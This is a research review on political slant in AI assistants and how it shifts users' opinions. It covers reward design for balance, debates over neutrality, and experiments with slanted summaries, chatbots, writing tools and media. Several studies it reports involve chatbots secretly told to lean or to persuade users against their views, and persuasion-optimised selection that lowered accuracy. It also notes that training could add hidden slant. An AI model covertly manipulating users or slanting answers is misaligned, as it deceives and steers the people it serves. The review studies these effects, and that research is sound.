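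For each of the "Tell me about" prompts, Gemini had already written an answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. The judge places the policy's answer between these two anchors, from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and separately rates how helpful it is. The reward multiplies a number for balance by a number for helpfulness:

$$r=r_{\text{bias}}(b)\times r_{\text{aux-help}}(h)$$

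Here $b$ is the score for slant and $h$ the rating for helpfulness. The published values give these rewards:

| Score for slant | Broken or unhelpful | Fence-sitting | Substantive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (midpoint) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 or 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 or 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying the scores for usefulness and balance discourages hedging. A substantive answer with a mild slant scores 6, while a perfectly balanced but noncommittal answer scores 4. A useless answer scores 0, however balanced it is.

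Training raised Qwen3-14B from 20.9% to 61.5% on Sentiment Consistency and from 51.6% to 95.1% on Helpfulness Consistency, ahead of every commercial model tested. Some of this gain may come from overlap between training and test, since one test template is almost the same as the training prompts and Wikipedia's list probably includes many of the tested topics. But the model also improved on templates unlike the training prompts, and its score for treating both sides alike rose from 82% to 98% on a separate set of paired requests published by Anthropic.

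The choice of judge affects the size of the result more than its direction. Phan and colleagues tried four judges, and the trained model came first under all of them, although its Sentiment Consistency was 61.5% with GPT-5.5 as judge and 45.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Among six commercial models scored by all four judges, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each ranked itself first on the average of the two metrics, though GPT-5.5's lead was only 0.2 points.

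The same method could increase slant if a trainer gave the highest reward to a score other than 3, because it would then favour answers that lean to one side while appearing neutral. The study reports no such run, so nobody knows whether this would work as well. The numbers in the reward table matter as much to an auditor as the prompts and the judge's instructions, which could look identical whether a project aims to remove slant or add it.

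Even a developer who sincerely aims for the middle depends on the left and right anchor answers that define it. Phan and colleagues tested four models as possible writers of these anchors. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, at least 94% of the left-right pairs differed strongly. With GPT-5.5, 55% of the pairs differed faintly or not at all. If the right-wing anchors were milder than the left-wing ones, the midpoint would shift to the left, and the trained model would learn to treat that shifted midpoint as balanced.

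### Whether symmetry is neutrality

Phan and colleagues treat bias as inconsistency. They argue that someone who hates cats is not biased against cats if that person dislikes all animals equally. This definition is practical because testers can check whether a model treats both sides of the gun control debate alike without agreeing on the right answer. It also avoids relying on a developer, whose own judgement may be in question, to decide which side deserves more scepticism.

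Paired topics can differ in ways that should affect the answer. One of the 50 pairs matches veganism with the carnivore diet. Researchers have studied vegan diets much more than all-meat ones, so an accurate answer needs different caveats for each. Another pair matches systemic racism with rugged individualism, and the templates ask models to argue that each is good. People on the left talk about systemic racism because they oppose it, so it isn't their counterpart to a value that conservatives admire. A model that hedges on only one of the two requests may be responding sensibly, but the metric could count it as biased.

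The taxonomy lists "false balance", giving equal weight to unequal arguments, as a form of manipulation, so the judge has to look for unequal treatment and also decide when equal treatment would mislead. It also lists preferential treatment based on group identity, in hiring or admissions for example. Supporters of affirmative action would say that listing it takes a side in one of the disputes under test.

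Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs reflect American and Western politics, that lopsided anchors would distort the result, and that the midpoint of an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position. They suggest that developers could aim instead for the views of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly chosen people who deliberate on policy. They also maintain that the training affects only the contested gap between left and right and leaves consensus positions alone. But the reward has no separate score for accuracy, so this depends on whether the judge's scores and the anchors reflect the consensus.

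Other researchers have chosen different standards:

- *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets a separate standard for each type of prompt, including factual questions, "should" questions and requests to argue a position. It treats false equivalence between well-supported and poorly supported claims as a failure.
- *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) asks for coverage that is fair and proportional, without exaggerating fringe views.
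- *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* looks for answers that people on both sides approve of equally and as much as possible. It mentions an alternative in which approval is proportional to how many people take each side.

A proportional standard has its own problems, because someone must decide what coverage should be proportional to. On rent control, proportion to expert opinion would favour the opponents, while proportion to public opinion might not. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* also gives reason to doubt that a written standard has much influence, because 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same when the researchers removed the definition of neutrality from the judges' prompt. The judges may already have been applying the same standard without it, or the definition may have little effect.

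Judges can also disagree about what even-handedness requires. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

The choice of questions can also change the result of a bias test. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, re-examined a Washington Post test of one-sided answers. Without the test's word limit, 16.7% of Claude's answers were one-sided, and with no system prompt, 9.3% were. When fringe questions were also excluded, none were. The post still found that answers presenting both sides often showed some preference for centre-left views, a slant that counting one-sided answers does not detect.

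*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers can't fully achieve neutrality and shouldn't always want it, but that approximating it is worthwhile. Symmetry seems a good approximation when the two sides disagree mainly about values and have similarly strong evidence. On rent control, it works better for the choice between sitting tenants and newcomers than for the effect on supply, where most economists lean one way and an answer that hid this would misinform the user. Publishing results for each pair, as well as the average, would let readers discount pairs they consider badly matched.

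### Whether tuning a stance changes framing elsewhere

No published study appears to have tuned only a model's stated stance and then measured its framing in unrelated tasks, such as summarising a news story, though existing work comes close.

Rozado found that models deliberately tuned to the left or right made policy recommendations that mostly matched their tuning, but a recommendation is still a stance rather than framing. The rubric experiment by Gaebler and colleagues measured lean in a way that could also detect slant, but only on political questions that asked for the model's view.

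In a different experiment in that study, a bias did move from one everyday task to another. Gaebler and colleagues planted gender stereotypes in preference labels for job recommendations. Conventional reward models fitted to these labels passed the bias on to the policy, which then gave more stereotyped recommendations for films as well as jobs. Rubric-based rewards passed on much less of it, because the rubric had no item specifying which gender should benefit. However, the two tasks were very similar, and gender stereotypes aren't political stances.

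Graham and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 on economics shifted its answers in eight everyday categories, including holiday planning and food choices. They also trained models on text that was slanted but not false. One set of food-safety answers was accurate but written in the voice of a wellness magazine, and a set of supplement advertisements made only research-backed claims, chosen to sell a product. Training on this tone and selective emphasis made the model push back less on other subjects. When users expressed dangerous delusions, its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58 after the wellness training and to 0.59 after the advertisements.

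Consistency training had a similar effect on politics. Phan and colleagues rewarded helpfulness and balanced framing, but the trained model's choices between policy proposals also became more centrist. On an axis where simulations of Bernie Sanders and Mitt Romney score −11.4 and +9.5, Qwen3-14B moved from −8.1 to −5.0. Stance and framing therefore seem to be connected inside the model, at least in that training on framing shifts stance, although this result comes from a single model.

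Prompting provides some evidence that a stance can affect other tasks. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave models political personas and asked them to label the sentiment of texts towards various topics, which doesn't call for an opinion. Strong personas often made the labels less accurate, and the study suggests that the role pulls the model towards its own associations with an issue. However, a persona prompt explicitly instructs the model to take on a role, whereas a tuned model receives no such instruction.

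The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could have left-tuned and right-tuned versions of one model summarise the same news stories, then compare how the summaries frame them.

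## What slanted assistants do to users' opinions

A slanted answer does little harm unless it changes what people think or do. To test this, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of an answer and compare the groups' opinions. They report the difference on the survey's scale and often in standard deviations, which allow rough comparisons between surveys with different scales. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations would move a person from the median opinion past about 8% of the other people.

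### Slant that nobody asked for

An assistant's default slant may already affect its readers. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave summaries of two historical events to 1,912 people, a sample resembling the US population. The events were the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some people read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write as a historian and teacher. Every version was factually accurate. The readers then gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

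People who read Wikipedia's text averaged 3.47, and those who read GPT-4o's default text averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. Two more groups read versions that GPT-4o wrote after the researchers gave it liberal or conservative opinions to adopt. The liberal version's readers averaged 3.67 and the conservative version's averaged 3.36. Measured from the Wikipedia average, the default slant therefore moved readers about half as far as the deliberate liberal slant did.

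The default result is less certain than the other two. When Shu and colleagues split the readers by ideology, they could not detect an effect of the default summaries on liberals, moderates or conservatives. The liberal version moved all three groups by about 0.2 points, while the conservative version had a detectable effect only on conservatives. They also used Wikipedia as the baseline, so some of the 0.1-point gap could come from Wikipedia's own slant. GPT-4o's default summaries of similar events tended to have a liberal framing too, but readers in the experiment did not see those.

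*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect on what people said they would buy, under conditions chosen to produce a large effect. Language models' summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in 26% of cases. The team then had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or a model's summaries of them. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. That is a gap of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, though the university describes it as "32% more likely".

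For this test, the researchers picked summaries that had changed the framing drastically, for example from negative to positive. Such changes are rare. An earlier version of the work, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), reported that four models turned a negative review into a positive summary only 1.4% to 2.2% of the time. The most common change was from positive to neutral. The purchase figures are therefore evidence about extreme reframing in a low-stakes choice, and a typical summary would probably have a much smaller effect.

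### Summaries written to favour one side

Many people now see AI summaries at the top of search results without opening an assistant. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of these summaries in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, an experiment whose hypotheses were registered in advance. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues, with an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary.

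Compared with no summary, the benefit version raised people's attitudes to the issue by 0.38 scale points and the harm version lowered them by 0.40, each about a quarter of a standard deviation. As a result, two groups that searched for the same thing but got opposite summaries ended up almost 0.8 points apart. The harm version also lowered people's intention to act by 0.35 points and their support for related policies by 0.34. The benefit version had smaller effects on both, and these could be due to chance.

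Moving the harm summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.26 points but had no clear effect on intentions or policy support.

The benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the issue and on people who trusted AI. This gives some support to the common objection that these experiments work because they use issues on which people have no settled view. But familiarity with the issue made no clear difference to how much the harm summaries changed attitudes, so it did not reliably protect people.

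### Chatbots told to lean

People using an assistant can ask it for the other side, which they can't do with a written summary. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether slant still changes opinions in a conversation. They had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats chat with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal or conservative for some participants and left it neutral for the rest. Participants weren't told that it might be biased. They had to send at least three messages per task, and sent five on average.

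In the first task, people learned about two obscure topics and rated them on a seven-point scale before and after the chat. Conservatives tend to support one of the topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Liberals tend to support the other, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. Fisher and colleagues report the results as regression coefficients, which can be converted into odds:

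- On the conservative topics, the conservative chatbot multiplied Democrats' odds of a larger rightward shift by about 2.7, compared with the neutral chatbot. The liberal chatbot multiplied Republicans' odds of a larger leftward shift by about 2.2.
- On the liberal topics, the conservative chatbot multiplied the odds of a larger rightward shift by about four in both parties. The liberal chatbot had no additional effect, because the neutral one had already moved both parties to the left.

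People's opinions moved even though only about 6% wanted the chatbot's opinion. About 81% opened by asking what the topic was.

In the second task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money between four services. They submitted a budget to the chatbot, discussed its feedback and then revised the budget. The table shows how the shares changed, in percentage points, for people whose chatbot leaned towards the opposing party.

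| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with a conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with a liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All eight changes are in the direction of the chatbot's lean. Compared with the group that had a neutral chatbot, four are statistically significant and the two for welfare are close to significant.

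The slanted chatbots and the neutral one used similar persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but emphasised different aspects of the budget. The conservative chatbot focused on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one on a more equitable society. This makes the experiment a fairly direct test of slant, although the instructions also told the model which position to take on each topic.

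People were probably easier to sway on obscure topics than they would be on abortion or guns. But unfamiliar topics are the kind people might ask an assistant to explain. Unfamiliarity is also less of a concern in the budget task, since most people already have some view on schools and policing.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

When an assistant helps someone write, its slant can also end up in the user's own argument. In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, Waldron (2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing tool that completed their sentences with a bias for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people without the tool to write a paragraph that agreed with the tool's bias, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.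 In the paper, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues judged that the change in opinion was probably temporary and no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising.

A follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people writing about social issues. Their attitudes again moved towards the tool's position. Suggestions had less influence when people read them as fixed text, so part of the effect comes from people working the suggestions into their own writing.

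*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. When an assistant suggests text as people write, they rely less on their own memory for ideas and spend more effort judging and extending its suggestions. A tenant drafting a letter about rent control might reject half of a slanted tool's suggestions and still write about the considerations it raised, leaving out others the tenant would have thought of without it.

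### Chatbots told to persuade

The largest effects come from chatbots told to change people's minds. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025, randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election.

In the American trials, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the shift was "a couple of percentage points", which he still considered substantially more than a typical campaign advert achieves. The two figures may refer to different groups of voters. Shifts were larger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles.

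In one experiment, 500 people discussed with a chatbot a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. When the chatbot argued for the measure, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points, PsyPost reports. Chatbots can therefore shift views a little even on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, about whom almost every American voter already had an opinion, and much further on an issue where voters have no clear party position to follow.

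In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The models moved people by about 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points, and one told to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

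A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. This is a reason to expect slant in a chat to influence users more than the same slant in a summary, although the comparison involved open persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a reward model, but theirs scored persuasiveness instead of viewpoint. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and a program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The reward model only chose between finished replies, so the chatbot's weights stayed the same.

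For open Llama models, this selection added 2.3 points to the average shift. It raised the shift from about 6 points to about 9 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their replies varied less, leaving little to choose from. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion. But imitation was enough to shift stances in the rubric experiment by Gaebler and colleagues, so it may be easier to teach a model which side to argue than how to argue well.

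Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Selection by the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims in the Llama models' conversations by 2.2 percentage points. Instructions to use facts reduced accuracy more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with those instructions and 78% with others. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

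The number of checkable claims a model made, true or false, predicted its persuasiveness better than falsehoods did. Falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people, since a large Llama model made more false claims when the researchers told it to invent information but did not become more persuasive. Models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. A criterion that rewards the fullest possible case for one side could plausibly have the same side effect.

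Critics often point out that researchers pay people to take part in such conversations. The British participants averaged seven turns, though they needed only two to be paid, so they seem to have been interested once they started. But they started a political conversation because they were paid to.

### When users choose what to talk about

In the most realistic experiment so far, people could use an assistant for whatever they liked. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant that resembled ChatGPT and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, gave them four weeks to get used to the assistant, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

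One group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever a natural opening came up. The other two groups used the same assistant without those instructions. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.49 points, or 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance.

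One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of people never saw a mention. After five weeks only a third had seen one, so Velez and colleagues added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested money-related topics on the home page. They calculate that reaching the same number of people without these additions would have taken 11 more weeks.

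The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the models argued openly. Even among people who received a hidden argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not shift more. To check whether the models were simply too weak to persuade, the researchers had both of them argue openly about basic income with a separate sample, and each was highly persuasive.

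This is strong evidence that slipping an aside into unrelated conversations has little effect. It is weaker evidence about a stance-tuned assistant, which could also slant the whole answer when a user asks about the issue directly. Velez and colleagues came closer to testing that in a side experiment, in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It was instructed either to present social media favourably or to weigh its advantages and disadvantages. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight-week campaign.

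People do not often ask AI assistants political questions outside paid studies. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in September 2026, in which about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues and 0.51% on elections or voting.

Some features of the experiment would exaggerate the effect that hidden persuasion has in ordinary life. The researchers paid for at least ten conversations a week, and they chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and it relates to everyday subjects like work. Other features would understate the effect. The instructions called for restraint and covered only one issue, while a general political lean could affect answers on many.

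### Slant compared with open persuasion

Slanted assistants change users' opinions less when they don't openly try to persuade, but much of the difference comes from how much relevant text users see. The table compares the main results. "Not available" means that a result has no comparable figure in standard deviations.

| What people saw | Average shift on the survey's scale | Standard deviations |
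|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's default history summaries | 0.10 of a 5-point scale | 0.14 |
| History summaries with a liberal slant | 0.21 of a 5-point scale | 0.28 |
| History summaries with a conservative slant | 0.11 of a 5-point scale | 0.13 |
| Search summaries stressing benefits or harms | 0.38 or 0.40 points | 0.25 or 0.27 |
| A requested chat with an assistant favourable to social media | Not available | 0.17 |
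| Eight weeks of hidden arguments on basic income | 0.05 of a 5-point scale | 0.034 |
| One openly persuasive chat on basic income | 0.49 of a 5-point scale | 0.36 |
| One openly persuasive chat on a British political issue | 9.4 of a 100-point scale | Not available |

Slanted text about the issue in question has roughly a third to three-quarters of the effect of the open conversation on basic income. The effect nearly disappears only when the text is rare and short. These ratios are approximate because the studies used different issues, populations and questions. They also compare a single exposure to each kind of persuasion, and an assistant that openly lectured its users would probably lose many of them.

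### Whether users notice, and whether warnings help

Users often don't notice slant. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised afterwards that it was biased. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, most people who wrote with a biased tool called it reasonable and balanced, and most completely rejected the idea that it had influenced them.

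People whose assistant covertly tried to persuade them about basic income rated it slightly more biased than people with the ordinary version did (by 0.12 points on a five-point scale) and slightly more likely to be trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they did not use it less during the study. The openly persuasive conversation raised ratings of bias about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also scored replies with a reward model fitted to users' preferences, which gave openly persuasive replies lower scores than stealthy replies to the same messages. Stronger persuasion therefore seems to be easier to notice and to make an assistant less pleasant to use.

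Noticing a slant doesn't necessarily stop it from influencing people. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between people who had recognised the bias and people who had not, although their sample was too small to rule one out. According to Nature Asia, participants in the Nature study knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it still succeeded.

Explicit warnings have a mixed record. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that telling people about the tool's bias, before or after they wrote with it, did not reduce its influence. Two 2026 studies that Velez and colleagues cite are more encouraging. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that models persuade less when people perceive them as politically biased, and Orchinik and Rand found that a brief AI literacy lesson helps protect people against political persuasion by AI. The results may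 differ because people can discount a chatbot's claims when arguing with it, but may come to regard a suggestion they accepted while writing as their own idea.

General knowledge of AI offers users at best weak protection against an assistant's slant. Fisher and colleagues found a significant association with AI knowledge in only one comparison, among Democrats discussing conservative topics, and two marginal associations in the budget task. Participants rated their own knowledge, and the analysis included that rating as a control variable, which tests only indirectly whether knowledge reduces the effect of slant.

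### How long the effects last

Researchers measured the effects of slanted summaries, slanted chatbots and biased writing tools soon after people used them, so nobody knows how long the changes in opinion lasted. Some of the effect of open persuasion does last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third of the effect in that study remained after more than a month.

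The best evidence on slant is again the social media experiment, where the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations over three weeks. For basic income, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the topic in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the last week. This difference could reflect an effect that fades within days, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to these groups.

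In the eight-week experiment, weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up, although repeated slanted answers could make up for fading. When an issue seldom comes up, a user's opinion may have time to drift back between slanted answers.

### Slant from a prompt and slant from training

In almost all these experiments, researchers slanted the model's answers with instructions rather than training. The same words have the same effect on a reader however the model came to write them, but a stance-tuned assistant might write different answers from the ones in the experiments. Fisher and colleagues gave their chatbots a position on each specific topic. A model trained on a general criterion might slant its answers less consistently, in which case its influence would be smaller than their results suggest.

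Training could also make the influence larger. It can affect topics nobody wrote instructions for, as the tests on held-out topics showed, and it can change how persuasive a model is. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that they believe differed only in OpenAI's later training. The August 2024 version shifted people's opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8.

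In the studies of history summaries and product reviews, the slant came from the models' default behaviour, and there is no sign that the developers intended it. No published experiment appears to have measured people's opinions after they read answers from a model deliberately tuned to take a stance. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run with the models that Gaebler and colleagues released.

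## What research on slanted news adds about effects at scale

An experiment can show that a slanted answer shifts the views of people who read it. The effect on a whole country also depends on how many people read such answers, how often, how fast the effect fades and what else they read. Nobody has measured this national effect for assistants, but researchers have studied slanted television, newspapers, search results and social media feeds, sometimes using real election results.

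### Fox News on cable

Fox News, a conservative cable channel, launched in October 1996. Local cable companies had little room for new channels and added it in different years, so by November 2000 about a fifth of American towns had the channel while similar neighbouring towns did not. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, treated this as a natural experiment, in which circumstances sort people into groups almost at random. They compared how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without Fox News, using data from 9,256 towns.

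Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News. Only about 35% of households could get the channel, so the national effect was 0.15 to 0.2 points. That was around 200,000 votes, probably enough to decide that very close election. Before the channel existed, the towns that later got it were not moving right any faster than the others. Republicans also gained 0.7 points in Senate elections, most of which Fox News did not cover, so the channel seems to have shifted viewers' general politics as well as their opinion of one candidate. The effect had not shrunk by 2004.

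However, *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) reports that almost 40% of the places in the comparison group actually had Fox News on cable in 2000. This error would normally make an effect look smaller, but with better data the estimate fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

By the mid-2000s nearly every cable system carried Fox News, so Martin and Yurukoglu studied its position in the channel lineup rather than its availability. People watch a channel more at number 25 than at number 65, and the number often depended on when a local company had a free slot. Moving Fox News one standard deviation closer to the front added about 2.5 minutes of viewing per week. Among the people whose viewing changed, this raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points. The channel's position did not predict how an area had voted in 1996, or how much local satellite subscribers, who had a separate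 national lineup, watched Fox News. The same method gave an imprecise estimate of zero for MSNBC, a rival that later became openly liberal.

Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of how people choose channels, change their views and vote. In the model, removing Fox News from cable would have lowered the Republican vote share by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because the channel's audience grew and its coverage became more conservative. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effects were larger than he and Martin had expected. The figures for later years are less certain than the comparison of towns because they depend on the model's assumptions about how influence builds up.

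### The persuasion rate

A channel with few viewers can have a tiny effect on an election even if it persuades many of the people who watch it. To separate persuasiveness from reach, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, use the persuasion rate, the share of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and were not already persuaded:

$$f=\frac{y_T-y_C}{e_T-e_C}\cdot\frac{1}{1-y_0}$$

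Here $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treatment and comparison groups that do what the message favours, and $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares that receive the message. $y_0$ is the share that would have done it without the message.

Suppose a party's vote share is 0.5 percentage points higher in towns with a new channel, the share of people who watch the channel is 30 percentage points higher there, and half of the population would have supported the party anyway. Dividing 0.005 by 0.30 gives 0.0167, and dividing that by 0.5 gives 0.033, so the channel persuaded about 3.3% of the viewers who wouldn't otherwise have supported the party.

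The table shows some of the rates that DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated from other people's studies and their own.

| Message | Behaviour | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| One to three mailed reminders to vote, New Haven, 1998 | Voting | 1.0% |
| Newspaper endorsement of Al Gore that readers expected, 2000 | Supporting Gore | 2.0% |
| Newspaper endorsement of Gore that surprised readers, 2000 | Supporting Gore | 6.5% |
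| Independent television channel critical of Putin, Russia, 1999 | Voting for anti-Putin parties | 7.7% |
| Fox News on cable, 2000 | Voting Republican | 11.6% |
| Door-to-door canvassing, New Haven, 1998 | Voting | 15.6% |
| Free subscription to the Washington Post, Virginia, 2005 | Voting Democratic, according to a survey | 19.5% |

These numbers depend on definitions. The rate for Fox News is 3% to 8% if a viewer is anyone who remembers watching in the past week, but 11% to 28% if a viewer must have watched for a full half hour. Martin and Yurukoglu, who counted minutes and looked only at Democrats who switched sides, put it at 58% for 2000 and 28% for 2008. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the rate also varies with the quality of the message and with what people already believe, so no single figure from cable news can be applied to assistants.

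### Paying people to change what they follow

People who watch Fox News mostly chose to, which makes it hard to tell how the channel affects them. In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla addressed this by paying some regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead. The 763 viewers in the study typically watched about 14 hours of Fox News a week (Fortune, 2022), and 92% were Republicans (CJR, 2022). Broockman and Kalla randomly chose more than 300 of them to receive $15 an hour for watching CNN, and quizzed them regularly to check that they did (CJR, 2022). Those viewers averaged almost six hours of CNN a week.

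After a month, the switch had changed viewers' beliefs, which issues they thought important and their overall political views, according to EGAP's *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Broockman and Kalla attribute this partly to "partisan coverage filtering", in which each network leaves out news that would hurt its own side. An assistant's omissions could work the same way. But the change did not last. Broockman told The College Fix, a student news site, that participants went back to their old channel and beliefs once the payments stopped.

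A slanted source doesn't always move people in the direction of its slant. In the Virginia experiment, some households received the left-leaning Washington Post and others the right-leaning Washington Times. Both groups later reported voting more Democratic than households that received neither, although the result for the Times could be due to chance. One explanation, which DellaVigna and Kaplan report in *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, is that either newspaper would have told readers about the scandals then hurting Republicans.

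Social media personalities can also shift opinions. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 during the 2024 election campaign and encouraged some to follow particular video creators. Those who earned money by passing quizzes about progressive-minded creators moved left on policy. Another group followed non-political creators, which helped separate the effect of political content from that of spending more time online.

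### Search rankings and social media feeds

A search engine can favour one side just by changing the order of its results. Epstein and Robertson's *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015) describes five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. It reports that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more.

The Indian experiment took place during a real national election and found a smaller effect. More than 2,000 undecided voters spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine that favoured one of three candidates for prime minister. NDTV reported that this moved about 12% of votes to the favoured candidate, enough to change the result of an election won by a margin of up to 2.9%. The margin is much smaller than the shift because many voters have already decided or don't use the internet.

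*Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* reports that 8.6% of people in one of the American experiments noticed the bias, and that their preferences shifted further than everyone else's. All these results come from short sessions with an artificial search engine, so they measure the effect a biased ranking can have on someone who has seen nothing else on the subject that day.

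Experiments on real social media feeds have found much smaller effects. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, and in other tests showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources. Neither change had a detectable effect on political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) points out that Meta was taking special measures against misinformation at the time, so its ranked feeds may have been milder than usual.

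Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer another explanation. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its ranked feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Moving people who had previously used the chronological feed to the ranked one shifted their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving people off the ranked feed had no comparable effect.

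The ranked feed promoted conservative posts, and people who saw them started following conservative activists. They kept following these accounts after the ranking was turned off, so their feeds didn't return to what they would otherwise have been. Tests that only remove a slanted source can therefore miss an effect it has already had. Party loyalty and hostility to the other party didn't change.

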